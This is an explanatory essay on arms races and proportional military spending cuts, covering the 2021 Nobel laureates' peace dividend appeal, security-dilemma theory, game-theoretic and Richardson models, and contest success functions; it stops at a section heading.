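# Arms Races and Proportional Arms Reductions Between Rivals

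## What a proportional arms reduction is and why it might work

A proportional arms reduction is an agreement under which rival states cut their armed forces or military budgets by the same percentage. A state that has twice as many tanks as its rival still has twice as many after the cut. The idea appeals to people who think that states arm mainly because their rivals do, and that much of this spending makes no one safer. Governments proposed percentage cuts in military budgets several times during the Cold War, and scientists and peace campaigners have since revived the idea.

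The case for a proportional arms reduction starts from the arms race, in which rivals increase their arms largely in response to each other. Britain and Germany raced in battleships before 1914, and the United States and the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons after 1945. Smaller races go on today. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), which keeps a worldwide database of military spending, attributes the military budgets of Algeria and Morocco largely to their long-standing tension, above all over Western Sahara. In 2025 Algeria's spending rose by 11 per cent and Morocco's by 6.6 per cent. Not every build-up is part of an arms race. Nigeria raised its spending by 55 per cent in the same year while it fought insurgents at home, and a neighbour's promise to disarm would not have removed the need for that spending.

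The physicists Carlo Rovelli and Matteo Smerlak describe how an arms race works in Scientific American's *A Small Cut in World Military Spending*. When an adversary spends more, a state must spend more itself or accept a loss of security. If it spends more, the adversary faces the same choice. Both spend more, and neither gains an advantage. Scholars of international relations call the underlying problem the security dilemma. What one state does to be safer makes others less safe, so they respond.

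This reasoning rests on relative security, meaning a state's ability to resist its rivals, given their strength as well as its own. A small army may be enough if the neighbours' armies are smaller. Spending ratios show only roughly where rivals stand. According to SIPRI, the United States spent 3.2 times as much as China in 2024 and 2.8 times as much in 2025. But much of the decline in American spending came from a halt in new military aid to Ukraine, which SIPRI counts as the donor's spending, so the change in the ratio overstates any change in what the two countries could do to each other.

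### Four kinds of limit

Any agreement to limit arms needs a baseline, the starting stock or budget from which the parties measure cuts. Suppose rival A's baseline is 100 units and rival B's is 60. The units could be warships, warheads or billions of dollars.

A freeze keeps both rivals at their current levels. A proportional reduction cuts both by the same percentage, which keeps the ratio between them. An equal-amount reduction takes the same number of units from each, which keeps the difference. A common ceiling sets one upper limit for all parties, whatever they held before. The figures below bring A down to 80 units in every case except the freeze, so that the results are comparable.

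| Limit | A | B | Ratio of A to B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 100 | 60 | 1.67 | 40 |
| Proportional reduction of 20 per cent | 80 | 48 | 1.67 | 32 |
| Equal-amount reduction of 20 units | 80 | 40 | 2.00 | 40 |
| Common ceiling of 80, B stays put | 80 | 60 | 1.33 | 20 |
| Common ceiling of 80, B builds up to it | 80 | 80 | 1.00 | 0 |

Whenever A disarms in these examples, it gives up 20 units, but B may finish with anywhere from 40 to 80. Only the proportional cut keeps the ratio of A's arms to B's the same. If both sides keep a fraction *k* of their arms, the new ratio is *kA*/*kB*, which equals *A*/*B*, and the difference between them shrinks to *k*(*A* − *B*). If both sides instead give up the same amount *d*, the ratio becomes (*A* − *d*)/(*B* − *d*), which rises as *d* increases if A started ahead. For example, if A starts with 100 units and B with 60, cutting 60 from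 each leaves A with 40 and B with none.

A uniform percentage cut also preserves every spending ratio when there are more than two rivals. In 2025, China spent an estimated $336 billion on its military, India spent $92.1 billion, and Pakistan spent $11.9 billion. If all three cut their budgets by a tenth, India's stays at the same multiple of Pakistan's and the same fraction of China's, so nobody has to negotiate the two relationships separately.

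### The Global Peace Dividend appeal

The clearest modern statement of the idea is an open letter that Rovelli and Smerlak launched on 14 December 2021 with the support of more than 50 Nobel laureates. The full text is in Prospect's *Fifty Nobel laureates* (2021). Most signatories were natural scientists, joined by three economics laureates (Eric Maskin, Edmund Phelps and Robert Shiller) and the peace laureate Tawakkol Karman. The signatories asked the governments of all UN member states to negotiate a joint cut in military spending of 2 per cent every year for five years. Half of the savings would go to a UN-supervised global fund to address pandemics, climate change and extreme poverty. Governments would keep the other half and could use some of it to redirect military research towards peaceful work.

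Five such cuts from the 2025 budgets of the two largest spenders would take the United States from $954 billion to about $862 billion and China from $336 billion to about $304 billion. The ratio between them would remain 2.8, while the difference would narrow from $618 billion to $559 billion.

The proposal limits how much governments spend on their militaries and lets them choose their own weapons. They have a wide choice of what to cut, because military expenditure as SIPRI defines it includes salaries, operations, construction and research as well as equipment. SIPRI's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026) discourages the term "arms spending" because armaments usually make up a minority of the total. The signatories also did not specify whether they meant 2 per cent before or after inflation. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, a budget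 cut by 2 per cent before inflation buys about 5 per cent less.

### Where the trillion dollars comes from

The signatories promised a "peace dividend" of as much as $1 trillion by 2030. Five annual cuts of 2 per cent would reduce yearly spending by 9.6 per cent, slightly less than 10, because each cut applies to a budget that has already shrunk. According to the letter, the world spends nearly $2 trillion a year on its militaries. Starting from $2 trillion, annual spending would fall to 1.96, 1.92, 1.88, 1.84 and finally 1.81 trillion dollars. The five-year total would be $9.42 trillion, compared with $10 trillion if spending stayed flat. That saves $0.58 trillion, well short of the $1 trillion the signatories held out.

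Rovelli and Smerlak supply the missing assumption in Scientific American, where they count the savings against the spending "that would result from current trends". The baseline for the dividend, in other words, is a rising one. How fast it has to rise is a matter of arithmetic:

| Yearly growth without an agreement | Five-year spending without cuts ($ trillion) | With cuts ($ trillion) | Saving ($ trillion) |
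|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 | 9.42 | 0.58 |
| 1.4 per cent | 10.43 | 9.42 | 1.01 |
| 2.0 per cent | 10.62 | 9.42 | 1.20 |
| 2.6 per cent | 10.81 | 9.42 | 1.39 |

Assuming that spending grows by about 1.4 per cent a year is enough to produce the $1 trillion saving. That was a cautious assumption at the time, since spending had grown by 2.6 per cent in 2020 and the doubling since 2000 that the signatories mention implies growth of roughly 3.5 per cent a year. At that higher rate, the saving would be near $1.7 trillion.

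The organisers have also given a higher figure of $1.3 trillion freed by 2030, with cuts beginning in 2025, in their description in MovingWorlds' *The Global Peace Dividend Initiative*. Growth of 2 per cent a year from $2 trillion in 2020 gives the same figure. Yue (2022), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also has the cuts beginning in 2025 and puts the yield at more than $1 trillion over five years.

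So the trillion is defensible, but a good part of it is money that governments would otherwise have added to their budgets. In the 1.4 per cent case, $0.43 trillion of the saving is avoided increases, and only $0.58 trillion comes out of existing budgets. The UN fund's half share of a trillion would be $0.5 trillion in cash, which would use up nearly all of the actual cuts. Governments would mostly be spared future increases and would have little new money to spend at home.

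### What governments have done since 2021

No government appears to have taken up the appeal. A month after the launch, Frost (2022), in *Nobel Prize winners call for 2% cut in global military spending*, reported that no country had backed it. In October 2022, eight months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Smerlak (2022), in *The Global Peace Dividend Initiative*, told supporters that the team still consisted of volunteers and had no funding. He mentioned a festival and some upcoming conference talks, but no government. The petition, *Stop the arms race to the bottom!*, has 64,776 signatures.

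Smerlak argued that the war had not made the proposal obsolete. He wrote that Western military budgets had doubled between 2000 and 2020 and had not prevented the invasion. This is a fair point, but it does not establish whether smaller budgets on all sides would have prevented the invasion, or whether larger ones in Ukraine and Europe might have.

Military spending has risen since the laureates signed. The latest world total at the time was $1,981 billion, for 2020, the figure in *Governments urged to use ‘peace dividend’ to help UN tackle pandemics*. For 2025 SIPRI estimates $2,887 billion, or 2.5 per cent of the world's gross domestic product (GDP), about 46 per cent more in current dollars. Inflation accounts for only some of the difference, since spending grew in real terms by 9.7 per cent in 2024 and 2.9 per cent in 2025, about 13 per cent in two years. By 2025 it had risen for eleven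 years in a row, and by 41 per cent over the decade from 2016. Haver Analytics' *Efforts to Mitigate Military Risk Have Unintended Consequences* places half of that 41 per cent increase in the last three years.

In 2025, when the joint cuts were to begin, twelve of the fifteen largest spenders increased their budgets. The exceptions were the United States, Israel and the United Kingdom. British spending fell by 2.0 per cent, the rate in the appeal, but none of the three countries was carrying out a joint reduction. Outside the United States, world spending grew by 9.2 per cent, and the American decline may not last. Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026, as SIPRI notes, and the president's proposal for 2027 would raise that to $1.5 trillion.

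The members of NATO, the Western military alliance, also agreed in June 2025 to raise their spending target from 2 per cent of GDP to 5 per cent by 2035, according to SIPRI's *Military expenditure* (2026). Three months later the UN Secretary-General published *The Security We Need* (2025), a report that member states had requested. It links rising military expenditure to greater insecurity and to less money for development. The report keeps the subject on the diplomatic agenda, although its call to rebalance spending falls far short of a treaty to cut military expenditure.

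The dividend is considerably larger when measured against projected spending, which the United Nations expects to reach $3.5 trillion by 2030 on current trends. Had the five cuts begun in 2025 from the 2024 level of $2.7 trillion, they would have saved roughly $2.7 trillion by 2029 against this projection. About $0.8 trillion of that would have come from spending less than in 2024, and the rest from avoiding the projected growth. The faster spending would otherwise grow, the more an agreement saves, even if the agreed cuts are small.

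### The argument, premise by premise

The percentages and the UN fund are details of one proposal. The underlying argument for a proportional reduction has five parts:

1. A state's safety depends on its strength relative to its rivals.
2. Cuts of an equal percentage leave relative strength unchanged.
3. All rivals can therefore save money without any loss of safety.
4. Rivals can agree on the ratio of strength that they will keep.
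5. Each rival can detect cheating by the others and answer it.

If safety depends on relative strength and equal percentage cuts preserve relative strength, it follows without further assumptions that rivals can make such cuts and save money without becoming less safe. To actually achieve these savings, however, they must be able to agree on a ratio and to detect and respond to cheating.

The Nobel laureates go somewhat further, claiming in their letter that each country's security increases while "deterrence and balance are preserved". Rovelli makes the same claim in an Italian article carried by Centro Riforma Stato (2021): every country becomes safer because the countries it regards as adversaries lose military capacity. But if safety depended on the ratio alone, equal cuts would not change it, so any gain must come from something else. The signatories suggest that an agreement would reduce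 animosity and with it the risk of war. The numbered argument does not depend on this effect. Its more modest claim is close to that of a newer campaign, the International Peace Bureau's *10% for All*, which holds that if every country cut its military budget by 10 per cent, "no nation loses its relative defensive capabilities". The campaign puts the saving at $271 billion a year and would divide it equally between domestic and global needs.

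Cutting every present budget by the same percentage preserves the existing ratio between rivals' spending, so they do not have to negotiate a new one. The laureates cite the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties as evidence that rivals can agree, and credit them with a 90 per cent fall in the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals since the 1980s. In those negotiations, adversaries bargained over weapons they considered vital, but only two governments and one class of weapon were involved. The appeal covers the entire military budget of every UN member. Vision of Humanity's *Rising military spending in a fragmenting world* describes today's build-up as a set of overlapping regional rivalries more than a single race, which means many pairs of governments would have to find their existing ratio acceptable at the same time.

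The letter's signatories do not discuss cheating. They name no inspectors and do not say what the other parties should do about a government that overspends. Their argument is incomplete without this, because a state that cuts its forces while a rival secretly keeps its own will end up with a worse ratio than the one it agreed to.

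## Why states that seek only safety still build arms against each other

Two states can enter an arms race even if neither wants anything the other has. The political scientist John Herz, who named the security dilemma in 1950, traced it to the lack of a common authority to protect groups from one another. The historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar idea at about the same time. According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), he saw no prospect that leaders and diplomats could overcome their mutual suspicion. A Spectator reviewer of his 1951 book thought he carried charity almost to excess. Two peoples "equally well-disposed at heart" might fall into deadlock, but the reviewer objected that the power of bad men is never negligible.

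Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, worked out when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours, but a state can rarely protect itself without threatening others. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast, stop any country's trade and cut off its colonies. The British tended to see only the danger to themselves. Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this view half correct, because Britain could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel.

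The usual explanation of arms races does not show why they should leave states less safe than before, as Glaser (1997) points out in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*. A state whose rival matches its build-up may end up as safe as it was, but with less money. For both states to lose safety too, something else has to happen: the new weapons may suit attack better than defence, or each state may take the other's build-up as a sign of hostile aims.

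### Two games that end differently

In 1903 a British officer, W. G. Nicholson, wrote a memorandum on whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If Britain alone built, it would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia alone built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. He concluded that Britain should build. Jervis, who quotes the memorandum, notes that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

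Whether rivals can keep to that outcome depends on how they rank it. Game theorists illustrate this with two simple games. In the tables below, each state either restrains itself or arms, and the numbers show how each state ranks the outcomes, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), with A's ranking first.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
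| A arms | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

**Stag hunt**

| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| A arms | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by arming, whatever B does. Arming gives A its first choice instead of its second if B shows restraint, and its third instead of its fourth if B arms. B reasons the same way, so both arm, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Promising restraint does not help, since each gains by breaking the promise. Restraint can last only if something outside the single round supports it, such as the threat of retaliation in later rounds.

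The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may run off after a rabbit. The only change in the table is that each state now prefers mutual restraint to arming alone. A's best reply is now to restrain itself if B does, though it is still to arm if B arms. Mutual restraint and mutual arming are therefore both equilibria, meaning that neither state can do better by changing only its own choice. Which one the rivals reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

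How much trust rival states need depends on what happens to a state that restrains itself while its rival arms. Jervis regards the fear of this outcome as the strongest force behind the security dilemma. He compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island and could wait until an aggressor had made its aims clear. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would have been in grave danger by then, so it claimed a right to interfere early in its neighbours' affairs, which threatened them. A state that can survive a broken agreement can wait and see. However, a state that is safe because it is much stronger than everyone else makes the others more fearful. Conditions are best for cooperation when a state would lose little if a rival cheated but a lot in the long run if the agreement collapsed.

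### Attack, defence and the four cases

Geography is only one of the things that make a state hard to conquer. Jervis reduces the rest to whether territory is easier to take or to hold, and whether a state can tell if its rival's forces are for attack or for defence. The two answers combine to give four cases.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals cannot tell offensive from defensive forces** | Doubly dangerous. Safety-seeking states behave like aggressors. Example: Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it. | The dilemma exists, but both sides can be fairly safe at once. Example: most periods of history. |
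| **Rivals can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. States get a warning when a rival buys offensive weapons. Example: a hypothetical world of missile submarines that are easy to hunt. | Doubly stable. Example: Europe before 1914, had its leaders understood trenches and machine guns. |

The balance between attack and defence affects how long a race goes on. Suppose one dollar of new arms offsets two dollars of a rival's. If state A adds $100 million, state B restores its safety with $50 million, A answers with $25 million, and so on. The race stops after A has added about $133 million and B about $67 million. If it instead takes two dollars to offset one, B answers A's $100 million with $200 million, A replies with $400 million, and the race has no natural end.

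When attack has the advantage, states also expect wars to be short and to favour whoever strikes first. They cannot wait for clear evidence that a rival is arming, because the war might be over before their own factories delivered anything. A mistaken belief that attack has the advantage has the same effect. Bismarck's quick victories had convinced Europe's leaders that attacking worked, and by 1914 both sides thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis writes that if the armies had known this beforehand, they would have rushed for their own trenches.

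A nuclear missile in a silo on land can retaliate against cities, but it can also destroy the rival's missiles in their silos, so each side has to watch how many the other builds. A missile on a submarine is a poor weapon against other submarines. If both sides keep their missiles at sea, each can decide how many it needs without counting the other's. Jervis concedes that this works only while both believe the ability to retaliate is enough. If leaders think that more warheads would help them prevail in a crisis, or that they could fight a limited nuclear war, each side again has to count the other's missiles.

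Most weapons are harder to classify as offensive or defensive. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, say there is not much distinction between the two in practice. This is an argument for simple percentage cuts, because rivals can make them without agreeing on what a weapon is for. Where the distinction is clear, rivals might do better to give up offensive weapons and keep defensive ones.

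### How a small suspicion can start a race

The stag hunt leaves a puzzle. If both states like mutual restraint best and both know it, they ought to be able to choose it. Baliga and Sjöström show how a race can start anyway, because neither state can be sure of the other's preferences. Each of two states decides whether to build a new weapon, and its payoff depends on what its rival does:

| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
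|---|---|---|
| **State builds** | −*c* | *m* − *c* |
| **State does not build** | −*d* | 0 |

Here *c* is the state's cost of building, *d* is its loss if only the rival has the weapon, and *m* is its gain from having the weapon alone. If *c* is larger than *m* but smaller than *d*, the state prefers to build if its rival builds and not otherwise, as in the stag hunt. If *c* is smaller than *m*, the state builds regardless of what its rival does. Each state knows its own cost but not its rival's. The cost can include more than money, so a leader who enjoys the prestige of a nuclear arsenal, or who wants to please voters in a district with an arms factory, has a lower *c*.

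A state that thinks its rival will build with probability *p* builds if its cost of building, *c*, is less than *pd* + (1 − *p*)*m*, where *d* is the benefit of building if the rival builds and *m* is the benefit if the rival does not. Suppose *d* is 10, *m* is 0.4, and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 8. Only the 5 per cent of states with costs below 0.4 would build regardless of what they expected the rival to do. But a state that sees a 5 per cent chance of facing such a rival will build if its own cost is below 0.88, which raises the share of builders to 11 per cent. When the risk is 11 per cent, states with costs up to 1.46 build, and the share rises to 18 per cent. Further rounds of the same reasoning raise it to 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100 per cent. Both governments go through this reasoning before either has built anything. Every state then builds, although there was a 95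 per cent chance that any given rival would have preferred mutual restraint.

Suspicion does not always spread like this. A race is certain, however small *m* is, when *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least as large as *c* for every possible cost, where *F*(*c*) is the probability that a state's cost is *c* or less. If 5 per cent of states are still aggressive but all the others have costs of 6 or more, the spiral stops where it began, because a 5 per cent risk leads only states with costs below 0.88 to arm, and only the aggressive states have costs that low. The number of aggressive states therefore matters less than the number that are only slightly less aggressive. Baliga and Sjöström find that the spiral also cannot take hold if everyone knows what one of the two states prefers.

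### When talk can prevent a race

Baliga and Sjöström find a way for free and unenforceable messages, which economists call cheap talk, to carry information. The difficulty is that every state in the game wants its rival to hold back, whatever it intends to do itself, so even an aggressor would claim to be peaceful. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that this makes communication particularly difficult in a stag hunt.

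Suppose each state can announce that it is a dove or a hawk before it decides. Normal states, which have high costs and little wish to build, say "dove". So do very tough states, which will build in any case and want their rival to stay unarmed. Fairly tough states say "hawk". Their main concern is to do the same as their rival, and a hawkish message removes the doubt about what will happen next:

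- If both say "hawk", neither builds, because each now knows that the other is not an aggressor. An aggressor would have posed as a dove.
- If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build.
- If both say "dove", normal states hold back and very tough states build.

When very tough states are rare enough, nearly all states are normal, so by far the most likely outcome is that both say "dove" and neither builds. Talk can then reduce the probability of a race from one to almost zero. This reduction is not guaranteed, because there is always another equilibrium in which both sides ignore the messages. Talk has no effect in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone knows that the rival gains by arming.

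In 1912 Churchill proposed that Britain and Germany pause battleship building for the following year. Germany rejected the offer, which Baliga and Sjöström describe as sincere and dovish. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's. Hitler, unlike the Kaiser's government, talked like a dove, but he signed treaties he did not intend to respect. The United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they signed the nuclear test ban in 1963.

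### Richardson's equations

The models so far concern a single decision. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist who studied the causes of the world wars, described how arms levels change over time. Let *x* and *y* be the arms of two rivals. Then

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left-hand side is the speed at which a country adds to its arms. The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and *a* and *b* measure how strongly the burden of its own arms holds it back. The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances and ambitions that do not depend on either side's arms, and a negative value for either constant means goodwill.

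Both speeds are zero, and the arms levels stay constant, when *x* = (*bg* + *kh*)/(*ab* − *kl*) and *y* = (*ah* + *lg*)/(*ab* − *kl*). The rivals return to that point after a disturbance only if *ab* is larger than *kl*, that is, if restraint outweighs fear.

In the first example, two rivals have *a* = *b* = 1, *k* = *l* = 0.5 and *g* = *h* = 10. Restraint outweighs fear, and both settle at 20. If they then agree to halve their arms to 10, fear of the other's arms adds 5 to each side's rate of building instead of 10, and the burden of its own arms subtracts 10 instead of 20. Grievance still adds 10, so each starts to rearm at a rate of 5, and both climb back towards 20.

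Now let *k* = *l* = 1.2 and *g* = *h* = −10, with *a* and *b* still equal to 1. These rivals feel goodwill toward each other but react strongly to each other's arms. The balancing point, 50 each, is unstable. At 60 each, both add arms at a speed of 2, and the race accelerates. If both cut from 60 to 40, the race reverses, and they disarm at an initial speed of 2 that also accelerates.

| Time after the cut | Stable pair, cut from 20 to 10 | Unstable pair, left at 60 | Unstable pair, cut from 60 to 40 |
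|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 16.3 | 64.9 | 35.1 |
| 4 | 18.6 | 72.3 | 27.7 |
| 6 | 19.5 | 83.2 | 16.8 |
| 8 | 19.8 | 99.5 | 0.5 |

A one-off cut therefore has a lasting effect only on rivals of the unstable kind, and only if it is large enough. Rivals that each start at 60 have to cut by more than a sixth to get below 50. Five yearly cuts of 2 per cent, as in the Nobel laureates' appeal, would bring them to about 54, and they would race again once the agreement expired. If the two have unequal arms, their total has to fall below 100 in this example.

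Keeping arms below their current stable levels requires a permanent limit or a change in the coefficients. Halving the grievances from 10 to 5 would bring both sides down to 10 for good. Raising *a* and *b* from 1 to 1.5 would do the same, for instance because voters had come to resent the cost. Reducing fear has less effect here. Even if *k* and *l* fell to zero, so that neither side reacted to the other, each would still keep 10 units, half its current arms, because of its grievances.

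Jervis thinks Richardson's theory fits the years before 1914 well, because military budgets then reacted sharply to increases on the other side. The theory's weakness is that its governments respond to arms levels by a fixed rule and never make decisions. An agreement that changed their expectations would have no effect in the equations unless someone altered the coefficients by hand.

Real governments also react late, since they need time to collect intelligence, pass budgets and build factories. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, study equations in which each side responds to the arms levels of some time ago. They prove that when restraint outweighs fear, the balancing point is stable only if the delay is shorter than

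π/(4*D*) × [(*a* + *b*) − √((*a* + *b*)² − 4*D*)], where *D* = *ab* − *kl*.

For the stable pair above, this limit is π/3, or about 1.05 units of time. An earlier analysis by Hill (1978) put it three times as high. With a longer delay, each side keeps correcting for a situation that has already passed, and in this example the lead swings back and forth by growing margins. If hostility does not rise in proportion to arms, the swings may settle into a lasting cycle or keep growing.

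Faria and Martynyuk's equations do not support their general conclusion that peace is impossible beyond some reaction time, even if both sides want it, because they delay a country's response to its own arms as well as to its rival's. If a country responds to its own burden at once and only learns about its rival's arms late, the balancing point stays stable for a delay of any length, provided that *ab* is larger than *kl*. Slow control over one's own forces causes the instability in their model, and better intelligence about the rival would not fix it.

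### Other reasons to arm

All of this assumes that at least most states want only to be safe. Glaser uses the term "greedy" for a state that would expand even if it were safe, because words like "aggressive" also cover states that expand out of fear. A security seeker that faces even one greedy state may want to expand at that state's expense to weaken it, which turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Randall Schweller, a critic of the theory, goes further and argues that where a greedy state exists there is no security dilemma at all, because other states' fear is justified.

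Greedy and insecure rivals call for opposite policies. In *Fear Factor* (2024), Glaser notes that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state with military strength. But the same strength makes an insecure state more afraid. A proportional reduction suits two insecure states well. A greedy state might also accept one if the cuts reduced its rival's ability to resist, or if it expected to cheat.

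Both motives can be present in the same region. In *Racing toward Tragedy?*, Liff and Ikenberry (2014) examined the military build-up around China, whose official defence budget had nearly quintupled since 2002 before adjusting for inflation. They found some competition that fits the security dilemma, but no full-scale arms race. In several other cases, the main cause was a real conflict of interest, where at least one side believed that the other wanted to change the status quo. China's claims in the South and East China Seas are decades older than its military rise, but its growing forces have made it better able to press them. Reassurance might calm competition that comes from the security dilemma, but it would not settle these territorial disputes.

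Offensive realists doubt that the distinction between greedy and insecure states is useful. John Mearsheimer argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that no great power can be sure of another's intentions, so the safest course for each is to become as strong as it can. On this view, even a state that seeks only safety has reason to want a better arms ratio and would be reluctant to give up the chance to improve it. Jervis accepts part of the premise, since leaders cannot bind their successors and a contented state may later become dissatisfied. But trying to get ahead may not be the safest course if it provokes rivals into arming. Glaser argues that states should not assume the worst when they are uncertain, because doing so leads to overly competitive policies.

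States build some arms for domestic reasons that have little to do with rivals. Armed services want larger budgets, manufacturers want orders, and politicians want jobs in their districts. Jervis expects cooperation to be especially hard where such pressures make arms attractive for their own sake. These pressures would raise *g* in Richardson's equations, and a rival's disarmament would not remove them. Domestic politics can also favour a proportional reduction. A government that wants to spend the money on schools or tax cuts, but is afraid to disarm alone, gains more from a joint cut than one whose supporters depend on military spending.

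Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, combines these explanations by asking whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself. If the state's situation requires more arms, building them is rational, even if the build-up provokes a war. A build-up that does not match the state's situation is suboptimal, and the race that follows makes the state less safe and war unnecessarily likely. A proportional reduction would be most valuable to states in a suboptimal race. If one state needs its arms to hold off a greedy rival, a reduction is riskier, and the case for it depends on whether it leaves their relative strength unchanged.

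### Do arms races lead to war?

Political scientists have counted past disputes to try to settle whether arms races make war more likely. Michael Wallace, in *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), compared 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. Paul Diehl repeated the comparison in 1983 with different rules and found a much weaker link.

| Study | Disputes after an arms race | Of these, wars | Other disputes | Of these, wars |
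|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 28 | 23 (82 per cent) | 71 | 3 (4 per cent) |
| Diehl | 12 | 3 (25 per cent) | 74 | 10 (14 per cent) |

Much of the gap comes from how Wallace and Diehl counted wars and arms races. Wallace treried every pair of opponents in a large war as a separate case, so the two world wars supplied many of his 26 wars. Diehl combined pairs that belonged to the same conflict. To identify arms races, Wallace multiplied the two states' rates of military growth, so a rapid build-up by one could count as a race even if the other did little. Diehl required both states to have raised their military spending by at least 8 per cent a year over the three years before the dispute.

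Susan Sample returned to the question in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), with data on great-power disputes up to 1993. She found that mutual build-ups did make war more likely, although nuclear weapons appeared to weaken the connection. But all three studies had looked only at states already in a dispute, so they would have missed any arms race that deterred a rival from starting one. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison therefore began with long-standing rivalries in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005), and identified arms races whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely.

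The evidence suggests that arms races are connected to war, and counts against the idea that they usually keep the peace. It less strongly supports the idea that ending a race would prevent a war. States arm fastest when they expect to fight, so the same quarrel may cause both the race and the war. If the quarrel is over territory or domination, and the states would fight with whatever arms they had, a joint cut would save money without removing the reason for war.

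## When equal percentage cuts leave the balance of power unchanged

A proportional cut by definition preserves the ratio between two arsenals. Premise 2 also requires each side to remain as able to resist the other as it was before. If rivals with 100 and 60 tanks both scrap half, one side's remaining 50 may or may not threaten the other's remaining 30 as much as before, depending on how the number of arms on each side affects who would win.

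Economists describe this with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's arms into its chance of winning or its share of the prize. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two families of these formulas. The outcome depends on the ratio of the two sides' forces in the ratio form, and on the difference between them in the difference form. Premise 2 is exactly true in the ratio form and false in the difference form.

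### The ratio form

Let *C*₁ and *C*₂ be the arms of two rivals. In the ratio form, the first rival's chance of winning is

*p*₁ = *C*₁ᵐ / (*C*₁ᵐ + *C*₂ᵐ)

The exponent *m* measures how much a lead in arms counts. With 100 units against 60, the stronger side wins with probability 0.56 if *m* is 0.5, 0.625 if *m* is 1, and 0.82 if *m* is 3. In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya treat *m* as a measure of noise. When *m* is near zero, the contest is almost a lottery, and as *m* grows without limit, the better-armed side's probability of winning approaches 1.

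Now multiply both sides' arms by the same number *t*:

(*tC*₁)ᵐ / ((*tC*₁)ᵐ + (*tC*₂)ᵐ) = *t*ᵐ*C*₁ᵐ / (*t*ᵐ(*C*₁ᵐ + *C*₂ᵐ)) = *p*₁

The factor *t*ᵐ cancels, so the chances stay the same, a property called homogeneity of degree zero. For example, if *m* = 1 and the two sides start with 100 and 60 units of arms, the stronger side's chance is 100/160 = 0.625 before both halve their arms and 50/80 = 0.625 afterwards. This holds for any *m* and for any equal percentage cut short of total disarmament.

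The two sides do not have to be equally skilled or equally well placed. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) gives a version of the formula that multiplies each side's term by a weight to account for an advantage, such as being the defender. Suppose the weaker side is defending and its arms count three times as much. Its chance of winning is then 180/280, or 0.64, and it is still 0.64 (90/140) after both sides halve their arms. Mountains or better training therefore do not undermine premise 2, as long as the cut leaves the advantage they provide unchanged.

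### The difference form

In the difference form, the first rival's chance is

*p*₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(*k*(*C*₂ − *C*₁)))

Here *k* measures how much each unit of the lead counts. The table gives the stronger side's chance of winning when *k* = 0.04, a value from Hirshleifer's numerical examples and not an estimate from real battles.

| Forces | Ratio form, *m* = 1 | Difference form, *k* = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
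| No cut: 100 against 60 | 0.625 | 0.83 |
| Both cut by a tenth: 90 against 54 | 0.625 | 0.81 |
| Both cut by half: 50 against 30 | 0.625 | 0.69 |
| Both give up 30 units: 70 against 30 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Both give up 60 units: 40 against 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

In the difference form, halving both forces shrinks the lead from 40 units to 20 and raises the weaker side's chance of winning from 0.17 to 0.31, so the cut favours the weaker side. Cutting both forces by the same amount leaves each side's chance unchanged in the difference form but favours the stronger side in the ratio form. Two governments that disagree about how wars are won could therefore disagree about which cut is neutral, even if neither seeks an advantage.

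Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe how to derive each formula from the role of luck. Suppose each side's performance in battle is its arms plus a random amount, and the better performance wins. With a suitable probability distribution for the random amount, this gives the difference form. If luck instead multiplies each side's arms, it gives the ratio form. A storm that sinks about ten ships whatever the size of the fleet is additive luck, and it matters more when fleets are small. A broken code that makes every ship a fifth less effective is multiplicative luck, which matters as much to a small fleet as to a large one.

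### Which form fits which conflict

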